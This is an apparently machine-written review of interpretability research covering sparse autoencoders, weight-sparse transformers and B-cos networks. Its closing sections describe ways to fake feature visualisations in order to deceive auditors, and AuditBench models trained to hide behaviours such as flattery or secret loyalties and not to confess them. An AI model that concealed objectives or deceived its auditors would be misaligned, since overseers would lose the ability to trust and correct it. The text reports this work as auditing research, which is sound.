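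People were right about 80% of the time. No network scored higher than GoogLeNet, the oldest of the nine, although the largest had 13 times as many parameters and two were trained on 400 million images instead of one million. The newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, scored slightly lower.

The 80% accuracy also depended on extreme examples. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with images from around the 99th percentile of a unit's activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and it fell further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. Units that people predicted well with the most extreme images often became hard to predict with less extreme ones.

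A unit can score high in this test without having a single meaning. If it responds to eyes and wheels, both will probably appear among the nine reference images, and a participant shown a wheel can match it to the wheels there. The test measures whether people can predict how a unit will respond, which is easier than explaining the unit.

Zimmermann and colleagues also checked in their data whether units that respond to few images are easier to interpret, and found no meaningful relation. This is evidence from ordinary networks that a narrow response does not indicate a clear meaning.

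Later in 2023, Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues replaced the human participants with a measure of how similar two images look (*Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*). They scored each unit by the average similarity of the five images that activated it most. In the early layers of a ResNet-50, the measure predicted people's choices moderately well, with an area under the ROC curve of up to 0.71, where chance is 0.5. It did worse in later layers, so they concentrated on an early layer with 256 units.

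Klindt and colleagues then looked for better directions in the same layer. K-means clustering, which groups activation vectors by cosine similarity and takes the centre of each group as a direction, worked best. These directions scored higher than single units, even when there were as many directions as units (256). They also split the units into a more interpretable and a less interpretable half. Clustering found equally good directions in both halves, so the less interpretable units seem to carry clear features that no single unit isolates.

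The method may make cluster centres look more monosemantic than they are. A cluster centre is an average of similar activation vectors, so the images closest to it will tend to look alike even if the centre represents several features that occur together.

### Probing neurons in language models

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues looked for the neurons in language models that carry a given feature. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect a labelled feature from at most k neurons. At k = 1, the probe finds the single neuron that best predicts the feature. They tested more than 100 features in seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

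Early layers showed clear signs of superposition, and the first quarter of the layers seemed to use far more of it than the rest. Compound terms such as "social security" had no neuron of their own there, and the models represented them through combinations of neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. In the middle layers, broader features such as "this text is Python code" seemed to have dedicated neurons. Larger models used fewer neurons per feature on average, but the pattern varied. Some features gained a neuron of their own as models grew, others split into finer ones, and many did not change.

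Gurnee and colleagues warn that they cannot prove that any neuron is monosemantic. A probe shows only that a neuron separates examples with a feature from the other examples in the dataset. For example, if the dataset contains only politicians' names and random words, a neuron that responds to people in general would look like a neuron for politicians.

### Why sparse activity is not enough

Training a network so that few neurons are active at once does not necessarily give each neuron a single meaning. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports that Anthropic spent a significant amount of time on this approach, and even trained language models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but individual neurons still had several meanings.

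They explain the failure with a single neuron that either fires or does not. The data contain four equally common features, A, B, C and D, which never occur together, and each predicts a different next word. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts perfectly in a quarter of cases and has to guess among three words in the rest. Its average cross-entropy loss is

¾ ln 3 = 0.82

If the neuron fires for both A and B, the model always has to choose between two words, and the loss is

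ln 2 = 0.69

Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings.

This argument also applies to template-matching units. The neuron in the example is already all-or-nothing, so a sharper response would not remove the incentive, but more neurons would. With three neurons, of which at most one fires, A, B and C can each have their own, and D can be represented by no neuron firing, which brings the loss to zero. So the problem arises when features outnumber the available neurons. This fits the results of Jermyn and colleagues, whose toy networks became monosemantic when they had more units than features.

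Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture would make a language model fully monosemantic. They instead used sparse autoencoders, which leave the model unchanged.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

Their autoencoder takes a layer's activation vector x and computes

f = ReLU(Wₑ(x − b_d) + bₑ)

x̂ = W_d f + b_d

The first line is the encoder, which gives the latents f, and the second is the decoder, which gives the reconstruction x̂. Each column of W_d is a direction of length 1, and b_d and bₑ are biases. Training minimises

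|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ

where λ sets the strength of the sparsity penalty. The fixed length of the decoder's columns matters, because otherwise training could avoid the penalty by shrinking the latents and lengthening the columns.

Each latent is an ordinary ReLU unit, not a template-matching one, so if latents have clearer meanings than neurons, the cause must be their number and their training objective. Bricken and colleagues also point out that the incentive in the four-feature example comes from the cross-entropy loss, so using squared error removes it.

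Among later designs, TopK keeps only the k largest latents. BatchTopK applies that limit across a batch of inputs, so some inputs can use more latents than others. JumpReLU sets a latent to zero unless it exceeds a learned threshold. Matryoshka autoencoders rebuild the activations several times, first from a small group of latents and then from larger groups that include it, which encourages the small group to learn broad features.

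### What latents gain over neurons

Bricken and colleagues applied their method to a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The researchers trained autoencoders with 512 to 131,072 latents on 8 billion activation vectors and studied one with 4,096 latents in detail. Of these, 168 were never active and 292 were active on fewer than one in a million words or word fragments. The researchers excluded both groups from their analysis.

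One of the researchers then rated neurons and latents without knowing which was which, using examples from the whole range of activation strengths. The researcher made 412 ratings of 162 neurons and latents. The median rating was 0 for neurons, meaning the researcher could not form a hypothesis, and 12 for latents. Ratings above 8 counted as quite interpretable.

A second test looked at effects on the model's output. Claude wrote an explanation of each latent or neuron from texts that activated it. A language model then used the explanation to judge which next words the latent or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing. This is good evidence because the autoencoder was not trained on those effects.

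The latents matched their explanations less consistently at low activations, so some may still have several meanings. Replacing the layer's activations with the autoencoder's output preserved only 79% of the layer's contribution to reducing the loss. A much larger dictionary, with 131,072 latents, preserved 94.5%.

### A score for single meaning

*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) proposes a monosemanticity score for units in image networks. It works much like the consistency score in *FaCT*, but it describes whole images, so it can't distinguish the part that activated the unit from the rest of the picture. It also rescales each unit's activations so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1. The score is

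Σ aₙ aₘ sₙₘ / Σ aₙ aₘ, summed over all n ≠ m

Here aₙ is the rescaled activation on image n, and sₙₘ is the cosine between the DINOv2 descriptions of images n and m. The paper's printed formula divides by the number of pairs instead, but that would give any rarely active unit a score near zero, and the paper reports scores up to 1.00.

To compare the score with human judgement, 71 people answered 1,000 questions. For each question, people saw the 16 strongest images for each of two units and chose the set that looked more alike. Each question received three answers, and the majority answer was used. People agreed with the score 55.7% of the time when the two units' scores differed by less than 0.1, barely better than chance. Agreement rose steadily with the difference, reaching 93.5% for differences between 0.8 and 0.9. The score therefore matches human judgement reliably when differences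 are large, but not when they are small. As in the *FaCT* study, people saw only the strongest images.

The study applied the score to CLIP, a network trained to match images with captions, and reported the highest score in each of five layers.

| Units | Number of latents per original unit | Highest score, range over five layers |
|---|---|---|
| Original units | – | 0.01 |
| BatchTopK latents | 1 | 0.57–0.73 |
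| Matryoshka latents | 1 | 0.82–0.86 |
| BatchTopK latents | 64 | 1.00 |
| Matryoshka latents | 64 | 1.00 |

These are only the best units, but in the last layer about 90% of the latents also beat the original units when there were as many latents as original units. The sparse objective therefore helps even without extra latents. Allowing fewer active latents raised the scores further but made the reconstruction worse. The autoencoder explained 31.3% of the variance in the activations with one active latent, 66.8% with 20, and 74.9% with 50.

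The gap between 0.01 and 1.00 probably overstates the difference in meaning, because the rescaling lowers the scores of units with negative activations. Suppose a unit outputs 1 for 100 photographs of koalas, 0 for 9,899 other photographs and −1 for one more. Rescaling turns the zeros into 0.5, so pairs of koalas carry only 0.04% of the weight and the score is close to zero. If the unit had output 0 for that last photograph, only pairs of koalas would count and the score would be high.

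Most of the original units in this comparison are also a weak baseline because they are entries of the residual stream, the running total that every layer of a transformer adds to. Gurnee and colleagues point out that the activation function encourages features to line up with individual neurons inside a layer, but nothing encourages them to line up with the axes of the residual stream.

### Templates inside the dictionary

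*Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) argues that the form of the encoder limits which features an autoencoder can find. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, so it can isolate a feature only if such a boundary separates that feature from all others. TopK keeps only the most active latents, which lets it separate features by angle, but it uses the same number of latents for every input, however complex.

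They then built an encoder called SpaDE that compares inputs with prototypes by distance:

f = sparsemax(−λ|x − wᵢ|²)

Here wᵢ is the prototype of latent i. Like softmax, sparsemax turns a list of numbers into shares that add up to 1, but it sets low shares to exactly zero. For example, if the squared distances to three prototypes are 0.1, 0.5 and 2, the latents are 0.7, 0.3 and 0 at λ = 1. At λ = 3 they are 1, 0 and 0, so λ controls sharpness somewhat like the alignment exponent does.

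The formula is closer to an ordinary unit than it looks. The squared distance equals |x|² − 2wᵢ·x + |wᵢ|², and |x|² is the same for every prototype. Sparsemax ignores anything added equally to all its inputs, so SpaDE gives the same result as

sparsemax(λ(2wᵢ·x − |wᵢ|²))

This is a layer of dot products with biases, followed by competition. Because of the competition, a latent can be fully active without a good match. If the squared distances in the example were 100.1, 100.5 and 102, the latents would still be 0.7, 0.3 and 0. An isolated Gaussian unit would output almost zero for such an input.

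Hindupur and colleagues tested the encoders on clusters of points in two dimensions, with each cluster representing a concept. They used the F1 score to measure how well single latents detected a concept. The score is 1 if a latent is active on every example of the concept and on nothing else. ReLU and JumpReLU latents scored 1 on a cluster far from the origin but never exceeded 0.5 on one near the origin, which no flat boundary could separate from the others. SpaDE latents scored 1 on both clusters.

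A second test used five clusters that varied in 6 to 126 dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions, while the other encoders adjusted how many latents they used.

SpaDE, using 200 latents, also had the most specific latents on DINOv2's activations for photographs of ten classes. Its best latents reached a perfect F1 score for four classes, including French horns and petrol pumps. These scores measure whether a latent matches a class, so a latent that combines several features of one kind of object may also score highly, as with the prototypes in Krotov and Hopfield's classifier.

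The tests also favour templates because they use concepts that exclude one another. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge this and add that SpaDE can produce latents that are too specialised. Its latents always add up to 1, so they cannot show two features each present at full strength. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) explains that reconstructions can extend without limit when concepts are directions, but must stay inside the region between the concepts when they are points. A model that treats concepts as points may therefore be unable to represent a feature at three times its usual strength, much like a Gaussian unit.

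### Objections to sparse autoencoders

One objection is that autoencoders find readable latents even in networks that have learned nothing. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. They had a language model explain 100 latents from each autoencoder, then scored how well each explanation identified the words that activated its latent. In many settings the scores were similar for random and trained models, especially larger ones. Scores fell to near chance only when each word received a new random vector every time it appeared.

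The latents in the random models, though, mostly responded to one word or a few at every depth, while those in the trained models became less tied to particular words in later layers. A latent that responds to a single word does have a single meaning, so its score may be accurate, but the score doesn't show that the latent reflects anything the network learned. Heap and colleagues recommend using random networks as a routine baseline, together with measures of how abstract a latent is.

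Bricken and colleagues had tried a similar control by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model. They found many latents that each responded to a single word, and others they could not interpret. Their evidence on output effects also weakens the objection, since those effects depend on the trained weights after the layer.

Another problem is that the latents depend on the size of the dictionary. Bricken and colleagues found one latent for base64, a way of writing data as text, in a dictionary of 512 latents, three in one of 4,096, and many more in one of 16,384. One of their dictionaries had over a hundred latents that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts. They call this feature splitting and suggest that small dictionaries summarise a more detailed set of features, so the exact size may not matter much. But feature splitting means there is no fixed answer to how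 many features a layer has, or whether a broad latent has one meaning or several.

Absorption is harder to defend, because an auditor who relies on a latent's description will miss cases. For example, the latent for words beginning with S may stay inactive on "short". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) counts both splitting and absorption as sources of polysemantic latents.

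Results on practical tasks have also been weak. According to Arora and colleagues, methods trained on labelled examples often outperform sparse dictionaries. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) tested single latents from a dictionary of about 131,000 as classifiers. Some of the best latents were related to their tasks. For example, the best latent for telling whether a historical figure was male activated on references to women. Other top latents seemed unrelated to their tasks. The paper concedes that an ordinary classifier might have led to the same findings, but argues that a classifier yields only the most relevant broad feature, whereas latents can reveal many separate ones.

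### Transformers with very few weights

Bricken and colleagues had tried making activations sparse. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI made the weights sparse instead. They trained small language models on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 remained. With so few connections per neuron, a model can't easily spread a concept across many neurons.

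The researchers measured the benefit by looking for the smallest circuit that could perform each task. A circuit is a set of units and the connections between them. They tested each circuit by fixing every unit outside it at its average activation. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as circuits in ordinary models with the same training loss.

One task was to close a string with the right kind of quotation mark, and the circuit for it has nine connections. One neuron responds to an opening mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head, a component that copies information between positions in the text, uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string.

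Another circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute this average and make the model close a nested list incorrectly. The model made this mistake, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. A correct prediction about unseen inputs is stronger evidence for an explanation than a plausible description of the examples that activate a unit most strongly.

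The method does not give every unit a single meaning. Only some neurons in the quotation circuit had the same meaning across all the training data, and circuits for harder tasks spread concepts over several units. The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability. Gao and colleagues had not scaled the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they doubt that such models will ever reach the frontier.

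In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has a role that can be described. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for those places, such as "after an opening quotation mark". A rule passed if restoring the weight only where the rule held recovered at least 75% of the lost performance, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25%. They excluded rules that applied to more than half of the text.

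| Model | Weights that pass on the text used to write the rule (%) | Weights that reliably pass on new text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, short stories | 21.4 | 9.6 |
| Ordinary, short stories | 13.2 | 1.5 |
| Ordinary, general text (Pythia, 70 million parameters) | 12.0 | 0.4 |

The two story models give the fairest comparison because they have the same architecture. Sparsity raised the share of weights with a reliable rule from 1.5% to 9.6%. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable rule. The fall from 12.0% to 0.4% in Pythia also shows how easily a description can fit the examples that produced it.

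### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Arora and colleagues question whether ordinary neurons needed replacing. They looked for circuits in Llama 3.1 8B, an ordinary language model, using sentences in which the verb has to agree with a singular or plural subject. Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because researchers used the entries of the MLP layer's output vector as the baseline, rather than the neuron activations that the layer mixes to produce that vector. Using the activations instead made circuits about 100 times smaller.

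A better attribution method closed the remaining gap. It replaces each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same result for the current input, much as a B-cos network reduces to one linear map per input. With this method, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons were enough to preserve the model's preference for the right verb. The preference hardly changed when they fixed all other neurons at their average values, and it almost disappeared when they fixed those 200 instead. Circuits built from autoencoder latents were no smaller.

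They also traced how the model finds the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 neurons with high attribution, they picked 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups such as "Texas" and "say a capital". For five of the six groups, changing the activations changed the model's top answer in the expected way. For most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the answer from the capital to the state.

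A circuit can be small even when its neurons are polysemantic. In the rotated pair, for example, two polysemantic units recover feature 1 exactly. Some of the neuron descriptions in the Dallas circuit also fit their roles loosely. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group promotes words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that people still need help to interpret circuits of this size, and they suggest grouping neurons automatically and describing them better.

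This work makes redesigned units harder to justify, because a template-matching network now has to be easier to audit than an ordinary network in which researchers measure the right activations with a good attribution method. The table includes B-cos channels for comparison, but the studies use different measures, so their scores can't be used to rank the approaches.

| Approach | Where features live | Evidence of single meaning | Cost | Scale tested |
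|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image units | Single channels or neurons | People predict extreme responses about 80% of the time, moderate ones much less often | None | Nine networks, up to 89 million parameters |
| Clustered directions | Combinations of units | Strongest images look more alike than for single units | Clustering after training | One early layer of a ResNet-50 |
| Ordinary language-model neurons | Single neurons and small groups | Some neurons seem dedicated to a feature; about 200 carry verb agreement | Attribution for each input | 8 billion parameters |
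| Sparse autoencoders | Latents in a separate dictionary | Median rating of 12, against 0 for neurons | Training a second network; imperfect reconstruction | Ratings in a one-layer model; circuits at 8 billion parameters |
| Distance-based autoencoder | Prototypes in a separate dictionary | Perfect F1 score for four of ten image classes | As above; suits features that exclude one another | 200 latents |
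| Weight-sparse transformers | Neurons, channels and some single weights | Circuits 16 times smaller; 15% of nonzero weights have a reliable rule | 100 to 1,000 times the computation | Tens of millions of nonzero weights |
| B-cos channels | Single channels | Consistency of 0.09 to 0.11, against 0.37 to 0.39 for latents in the same networks | Up to 0.8 points of accuracy in those networks | ImageNet classifiers |

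## What can be audited in a template-matching network

Each unit in a B-cos network is a dot product multiplied by a scaling factor. An auditor can therefore calculate how much each part of an input contributed to an output without choosing a linear replacement for each nonlinear step. Arora and colleagues had to choose such replacements to trace a circuit in an ordinary network. How useful the B-cos calculation is depends on whether the auditor can read the result and whether the question concerns only that input.

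### One matrix for each input

A B-cos unit with weights w of length 1 and input a outputs

(|cos θ|^(B−1) w)·a

The expression in brackets is a weight vector that depends on the input. Stacking these vectors for all the units in a layer gives a matrix, and multiplying the matrix by the layer's input gives the layer's output. As Böhle and colleagues show, a network with L layers then computes

W_L(a_L) ⋯ W₂(a₂) W₁(x) x = W(x) x

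where a₂ to a_L are the inputs to the later layers. The product of the matrices is a single matrix, W(x), with one row for each class. Multiplying each entry of a class's row by the corresponding input entry gives that entry's contribution, and the contributions add up exactly to the class score. Subtracting one class's contributions from another's explains the gap between their scores in the same way.

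For example, a unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) and B = 2 receives the input (3, 4). The input points in the same direction as the weights, so the scaling factor is 1. The output is 5, with contributions of 1.8 and 3.2. Suppose a unit in the next layer also has weights (0.6, 0.8) and receives this 5 together with a 0 from another unit. The cosine between its input and its weights is 0.6, so its scaling factor is 0.6. It multiplies the 5 by this factor and by the first weight, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, and outputs 1.8. The original inputs contribute 0.36 × 1.8 = 0.65 and 0.36 × 3.2 = 1.15, which again add up to the output.

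Networks of ReLU units without biases have an exact summary too. An active unit's row is its weight vector, and an inactive unit's row is all zeros. Böhle and colleagues accept that this summary is accurate but say people usually can't interpret it. Groß and colleagues likewise note that the rewriting works for ReLU networks, but that the resulting weights don't generally show what the network has learned to match. The case for B-cos networks is therefore that alignment makes W(x) readable, since ReLU networks have an exact summary without alignment.

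### What happens when an input changes

The two inputs contribute 1.8 and 3.2 to the output, but removing the second lowers the output by 3.92. With the input (3, 0), the dot product is 1.8 and the cosine is 0.6, so the output is 1.08. The drop is larger than 3.2 because the remaining input matches the template less well.

The table repeats the calculation for other exponents. The contributions are 1.8 and 3.2 in every row because the original input matches the weights perfectly.

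| B | Fall after removing the first input | Fall after removing the second input | Sum of the two falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.80 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| 2 | 2.44 | 3.92 | 6.36 |
| 4 | 3.36 | 4.61 | 7.97 |

As a unit gets sharper, its output depends more on having both inputs, and the contributions become a worse guide to the effect of removing one. An input can even affect the output when its contribution is zero. With weights (1, 0), B = 2 and inputs (1, 3), the output is 0.32 and the second input contributes zero, but removing it raises the output to 1.

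If a change to the input doesn't switch any unit on or off, the summary matrix of a ReLU network without biases stays the same and predicts the new output exactly. This is an advantage over B-cos networks with B above 1, whose matrix usually changes as soon as the direction of the input does.

An output can also be divided exactly among its inputs in more than one way. For the input (4, 3), the unit with weights (0.6, 0.8) outputs 4.61 at B = 2, and W(x) assigns 2.30 to each input. Multiplying each input by the output's gradient with respect to it instead gives 1.66 and 2.95, which also add up to 4.61. Removing only the first input lowers the output by 2.69, and removing only the second lowers it by 3.17. An auditor who wants to know what would happen without part of an input has to run the network again, as Parchami-Araghi and colleagues did when they deleted latents.

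### What the sum can leave out

Exact sums also require that nothing else adds to the output. Böhle and colleagues checked how much biases matter in small networks trained on CIFAR-10. With batch normalisation, biases accounted for most of the gap between the two highest-scoring classes in some networks, so an explanation using only the image's contributions would have omitted the main reason for the decision. With layer normalisation, the biases did not seem decisive.

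At inference, batch normalisation subtracts an average recorded during training. This constant acts as a bias even after the learned biases are removed, so Böhle and colleagues removed that step too. The one exception is in their vision transformers, which add a learned vector to each image patch to mark its position. The pixel contributions are incomplete because they leave out the part of the output that comes from these vectors, though Böhle and colleagues found no harm to interpretability in their experiments.

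A less obvious problem is that the B-cos summary doesn't explain how an attention layer weights different positions. The layer first calculates how much each position should draw on every other, then uses these shares to mix information from the positions. The summary treats the shares as fixed, so it credits an input for the information that the layer copies from it but not for its effect on the shares. In the quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues found, such a summary would credit the neuron that supplies the type of mark but not the one that helps the attention head locate the mark, although the head needs both.

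### Image edges as a hidden bias

Some B-cos networks used image edges to raise the scores of all classes, which in effect acted as a bias. Böhle and colleagues noticed this when the contribution maps of a ResNet-18 highlighted the edges of every image.

Suppose there are three classes. The edges add 10 to each score, and the object adds nothing to the correct class but subtracts 12 from each of the others, so the scores are 10, −2 and −2. The network gives the right answer, but the map for the correct class shows only edges. Subtracting each contribution's average over the classes removes the edges and leaves the object with 8, −4 and −4. When Böhle and colleagues made this correction to the real maps, the explanations became specific to the object, which supports their account.

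After the network was retrained with a different target for wrong classes, its maps concentrated on the objects. The evidence that this fixed the problem is mainly pictures, but the process is a good example of an audit. The maps showed something odd, a calculation tested an explanation for it, and retraining removed the cause. The example also shows that an exact map can be unhelpful until someone works out what the network is doing.

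### Grid patterns in chest X-rays

The maps can also contain patterns that come from the network's design. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Anti-Aliased B-cos Networks* (Kleinmann, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2025) reports grids across the maps of networks trained to detect disease in chest X-rays, and attributes the grids to strided convolutions, which reduce an image's resolution by skipping positions. A kernel that is three pixels wide and moves two pixels at a time reads every second pixel twice and the others once. A grid can therefore accurately reflect part of the calculation even though it has nothing to do with the patient's lungs.

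Kleinmann and colleagues changed the network instead of smoothing the pictures. They apply the convolutions at every position, and a separate step filters out fine detail before reducing the resolution. This made the maps visibly cleaner. The B-cos ResNet-50 diagnosed pneumonia about as well as an ordinary ResNet-50 (82.7% accuracy against 82.9%).

The paper measures the maps by the share of positive attribution that falls inside boxes marking the disease. It compares B-cos maps with those from LayerCAM, a heat-map method, applied to an ordinary ResNet-50. A revised version repeats the comparison with 15 training runs for each network. The table gives the shares in per cent.

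| X-rays and version | LayerCAM, ordinary network | Standard B-cos | B-cos with filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pneumonia, first version | 23.8 | 11.2 | 28.3 |
| Pneumonia, revised version | 16.2 | 24.1 | 20.1–21.1 |
| 14 abnormalities, first version | 22.0 | 28.0 | 29.0 |
| 14 abnormalities, revised version | 9.2 | 9.4 | 9.0–9.9 |

The boxes cover about 12% of the image, so in the first row the standard B-cos maps did no better than spreading the attribution evenly. Filtering more than doubled the score. But in the revised pneumonia experiment, the standard maps scored highest and filtering lowered the score, though it roughly doubled another measure, the overlap between map and box. The two versions altered and sampled the training images differently, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Still, if filtering had a robust advantage, the order of the methods should not change so much.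 The evidence that filtering removes grids is much stronger than the evidence that it helps the maps find disease.

In the first version, 39% of the attribution in the filtered maps was inside the box for pneumonia cases that the network detected, compared with only 8% for cases that it missed. A doctor therefore couldn't rely on these maps to find what the network had overlooked.

### Language models

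*B-cos LM* converts BERT and two related language models into B-cos networks that classify texts. The conversion removes the biases, raises B to 1.5 and trains the network on the task. Accuracy fell by at most about 1 percentage point on news topics and hate speech, but by 4.2 points on film reviews. Additional training on general text before the task reduced that drop to 2.3 points.

The main test of the explanations masks words, so it directly checks whether contributions predict the effects of changing the input. Its score, comprehensiveness, is the average fall in the predicted class's probability after masking the words with the largest contributions, with the share of masked words varied from 10% to 90%. With BERT, the B-cos explanations scored 64.2 on news, 75.3 on reviews and 59.7 on hate speech, while the best existing methods applied to ordinary BERT scored 52.2, 58.3 and 44.9.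 The contributions therefore predict the effects of removing words fairly well on average, though the one-unit example shows that they can't do so exactly.

Part of this gain comes from the network rather than the explanation method. The B-cos explanations beat the best existing method for each task by an average of 14.6 points when the existing methods explained ordinary BERT, and by 8.7 points when they explained the same B-cos networks.

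An ablation on hate speech separates the effect of the exponent from the effects of the other changes. The second measure in the table is the share of each class's positive attribution that falls in the text of that class when two texts from different classes are joined.

| Network and explanation | Comprehensiveness | Attribution in the right text (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT, W(x) without the bias terms | 44.9 | 70.2 |
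| B-cos BERT, B = 1 | 57.2 | 70.2 |
| B-cos BERT, B = 1.5 | 59.7 | 77.6 |
| B-cos BERT, B = 1.5, gradient times input | 44.9 | 53.6 |

Most of the gain in comprehensiveness appears at B = 1, where the units don't sharpen their matches, so it must come from the other changes, such as removing biases and using a different loss. The exponent accounts for all of the improvement in the second measure. In the last row, gradients did much worse on the same network, which shows that the choice of how to divide an output matters in practice.

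Five annotators, all students in computer science or computational linguistics, also rated explanations for 50 texts. They found the B-cos explanations significantly easier to understand than those of three existing methods, and closer to how a person would justify the prediction. Similarity to human reasoning is a poor guide for an audit, because an accurate explanation of a bad decision should look wrong to people.

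Raising B further made the explanations worse at predicting the effect of removing words. These results come from a separate set of runs on hate speech.

| B | Accuracy (%) | Comprehensiveness | Attribution in the right text (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.6 | 55.1 | 69.8 |
| 1.5 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 77.8 |
| 2 | 77.5 | 54.4 | 76.8 |
| 2.5 | 73.6 | 27.1 | 77.3 |

*B-cos LM* attributes the fall to sparsity at B = 2.5, where most words receive a contribution close to zero, so their ranking means little. Every row uses the same formula for the contributions, so the formula cannot guarantee a useful ranking.

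At B = 2.5 the network also relied more on the two markers that begin and end every text, and it classified too many texts as toxic. About 60% of the training texts were toxic, so constantly favouring that label would often have been correct. The markers seem to have served as a bias, much as the image edges did.

Sharper matching also strengthened a prejudice in the data. Among comments containing the word "black", 49% were labelled toxic. Ordinary BERT called 53% of them toxic, and the B-cos networks called 60%, 57% and 74% toxic at B = 1, 1.5 and 2.5. The percentages fit a sample of only 102 comments, so the first two B-cos networks differ by three comments, but the jump at 2.5 is larger. The explanations made the prejudice easy to find. In one non-toxic comment, the explanation highlighted the word "blacks". Replacing it with "whites" confirmed the prejudice, lowering the network's confidence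 that the comment was toxic from 99.7% to 6.8% at B = 2.5, and from 69.9% to 53.9% at B = 1.

### Graph networks

Groß and colleagues calculate the contribution of every node in a graph, such as every atom in a molecule, and check whether the largest contributions come from the nodes known to determine the class. If eight nodes determine the class, they take the eight nodes with the largest contributions and divide the number of nodes in both groups by the number in at least one. For the molecules with two halogen atoms, the B-cos networks scored 0.96. Integrated gradients on an ordinary network scored 0.83, and GNNExplainer, a method designed for graphs, scored 0.36. The B-cos explanation took about 1 millisecond per molecule, compared with 316 milliseconds for GNNExplainer.

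The effect on the F1 score depended on the task. The score fell from 0.80 to 0.72 on a set of compounds tested against lung cancer and from 0.79 to 0.73 on molecules tested against HIV, but rose from 0.86 to 0.93 on handwritten digits converted into graphs.

High agreement with the known nodes is evidence that the network learned the right rule and that the explanation shows it, but the score can't separate the two, because a faithful explanation would score badly if the network used the wrong atoms. Groß and colleagues therefore say that their scores measure plausibility, and they base their claim of faithfulness on the exact sum. For molecules, the networks add the types of chemical bond to the atoms' signals, so the sum includes contributions from atoms but not from bonds. An auditor therefore can't use the contributions to check whether a prediction depends on a double bond.

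### Pictures that a network's builder can fake

Some audits of ordinary image networks rely on feature visualisation. A program starts with an arbitrary image and keeps changing its pixels to increase a unit's activation. The final image is supposed to show what the unit detects. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) tested whether someone could deceive an auditor who uses these images. It calls a visualisation method unreliable if a network's builder can change a unit's visualisation without changing its behaviour on relevant test data. It presents two ways to do this, an added "fooling circuit" and "silent units", and shows that the visualisations can be completely independent of what the network does with natural images.

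The trick works because visualisation explores images that look unlike any photograph, and a network can respond differently to them. The study is a proof of concept and doesn't show whether anyone would try this in a real audit. Feature visualisation also has problems without deliberate manipulation. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that many visualisations are uninterpretable, and that experiments found them no better than real images for understanding what activates a unit.

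B-cos maps avoid this trick because they describe the network's calculation on the actual photograph, and a silent unit contributes nothing to that calculation. For the same reason, an auditor can't use the map to find a unit that is silent on that photograph but would respond to another image.

### Searching for hidden behaviour

Researchers have recently audited language models to find behaviour that appears only on unusual inputs. In a 2025 experiment by Samuel Marks and colleagues, four teams searched a language model for an objective that its trainers had hidden. Three teams found it, using sparse autoencoders, unusual prompts and searches of the training data. Because they combined several methods on one model, the experiment gives little evidence of how much the autoencoders helped.

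Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made a broader comparison in *AuditBench*. They gave each copy of Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. Some copies learned their behaviour from example conversations and others from documents describing it. The researchers then trained each copy, in one of two ways, not to confess it, which produced 56 models.

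The auditor was a language model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It questioned a model, sometimes with an extra tool, and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. An audit succeeded if any guess was right. With conversation alone, the auditor succeeded in 35.5% of audits.

| Tool added to conversation | Success (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5 |
| Many prompts that make the model continue raw text | 58.0 |
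| Many prompts that make the model write the user's next message | 53.2 |
| Many prompts that supply the start of the model's answer | 51.6 |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3 |

The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals, and a second language model wrote the prompts for them. When the auditor had to write its own prompts for the same techniques, it did no better than with conversation alone. Sparse autoencoders helped little with any type of model. Other tools that read or changed activations helped somewhat with the models that were easiest to audit.

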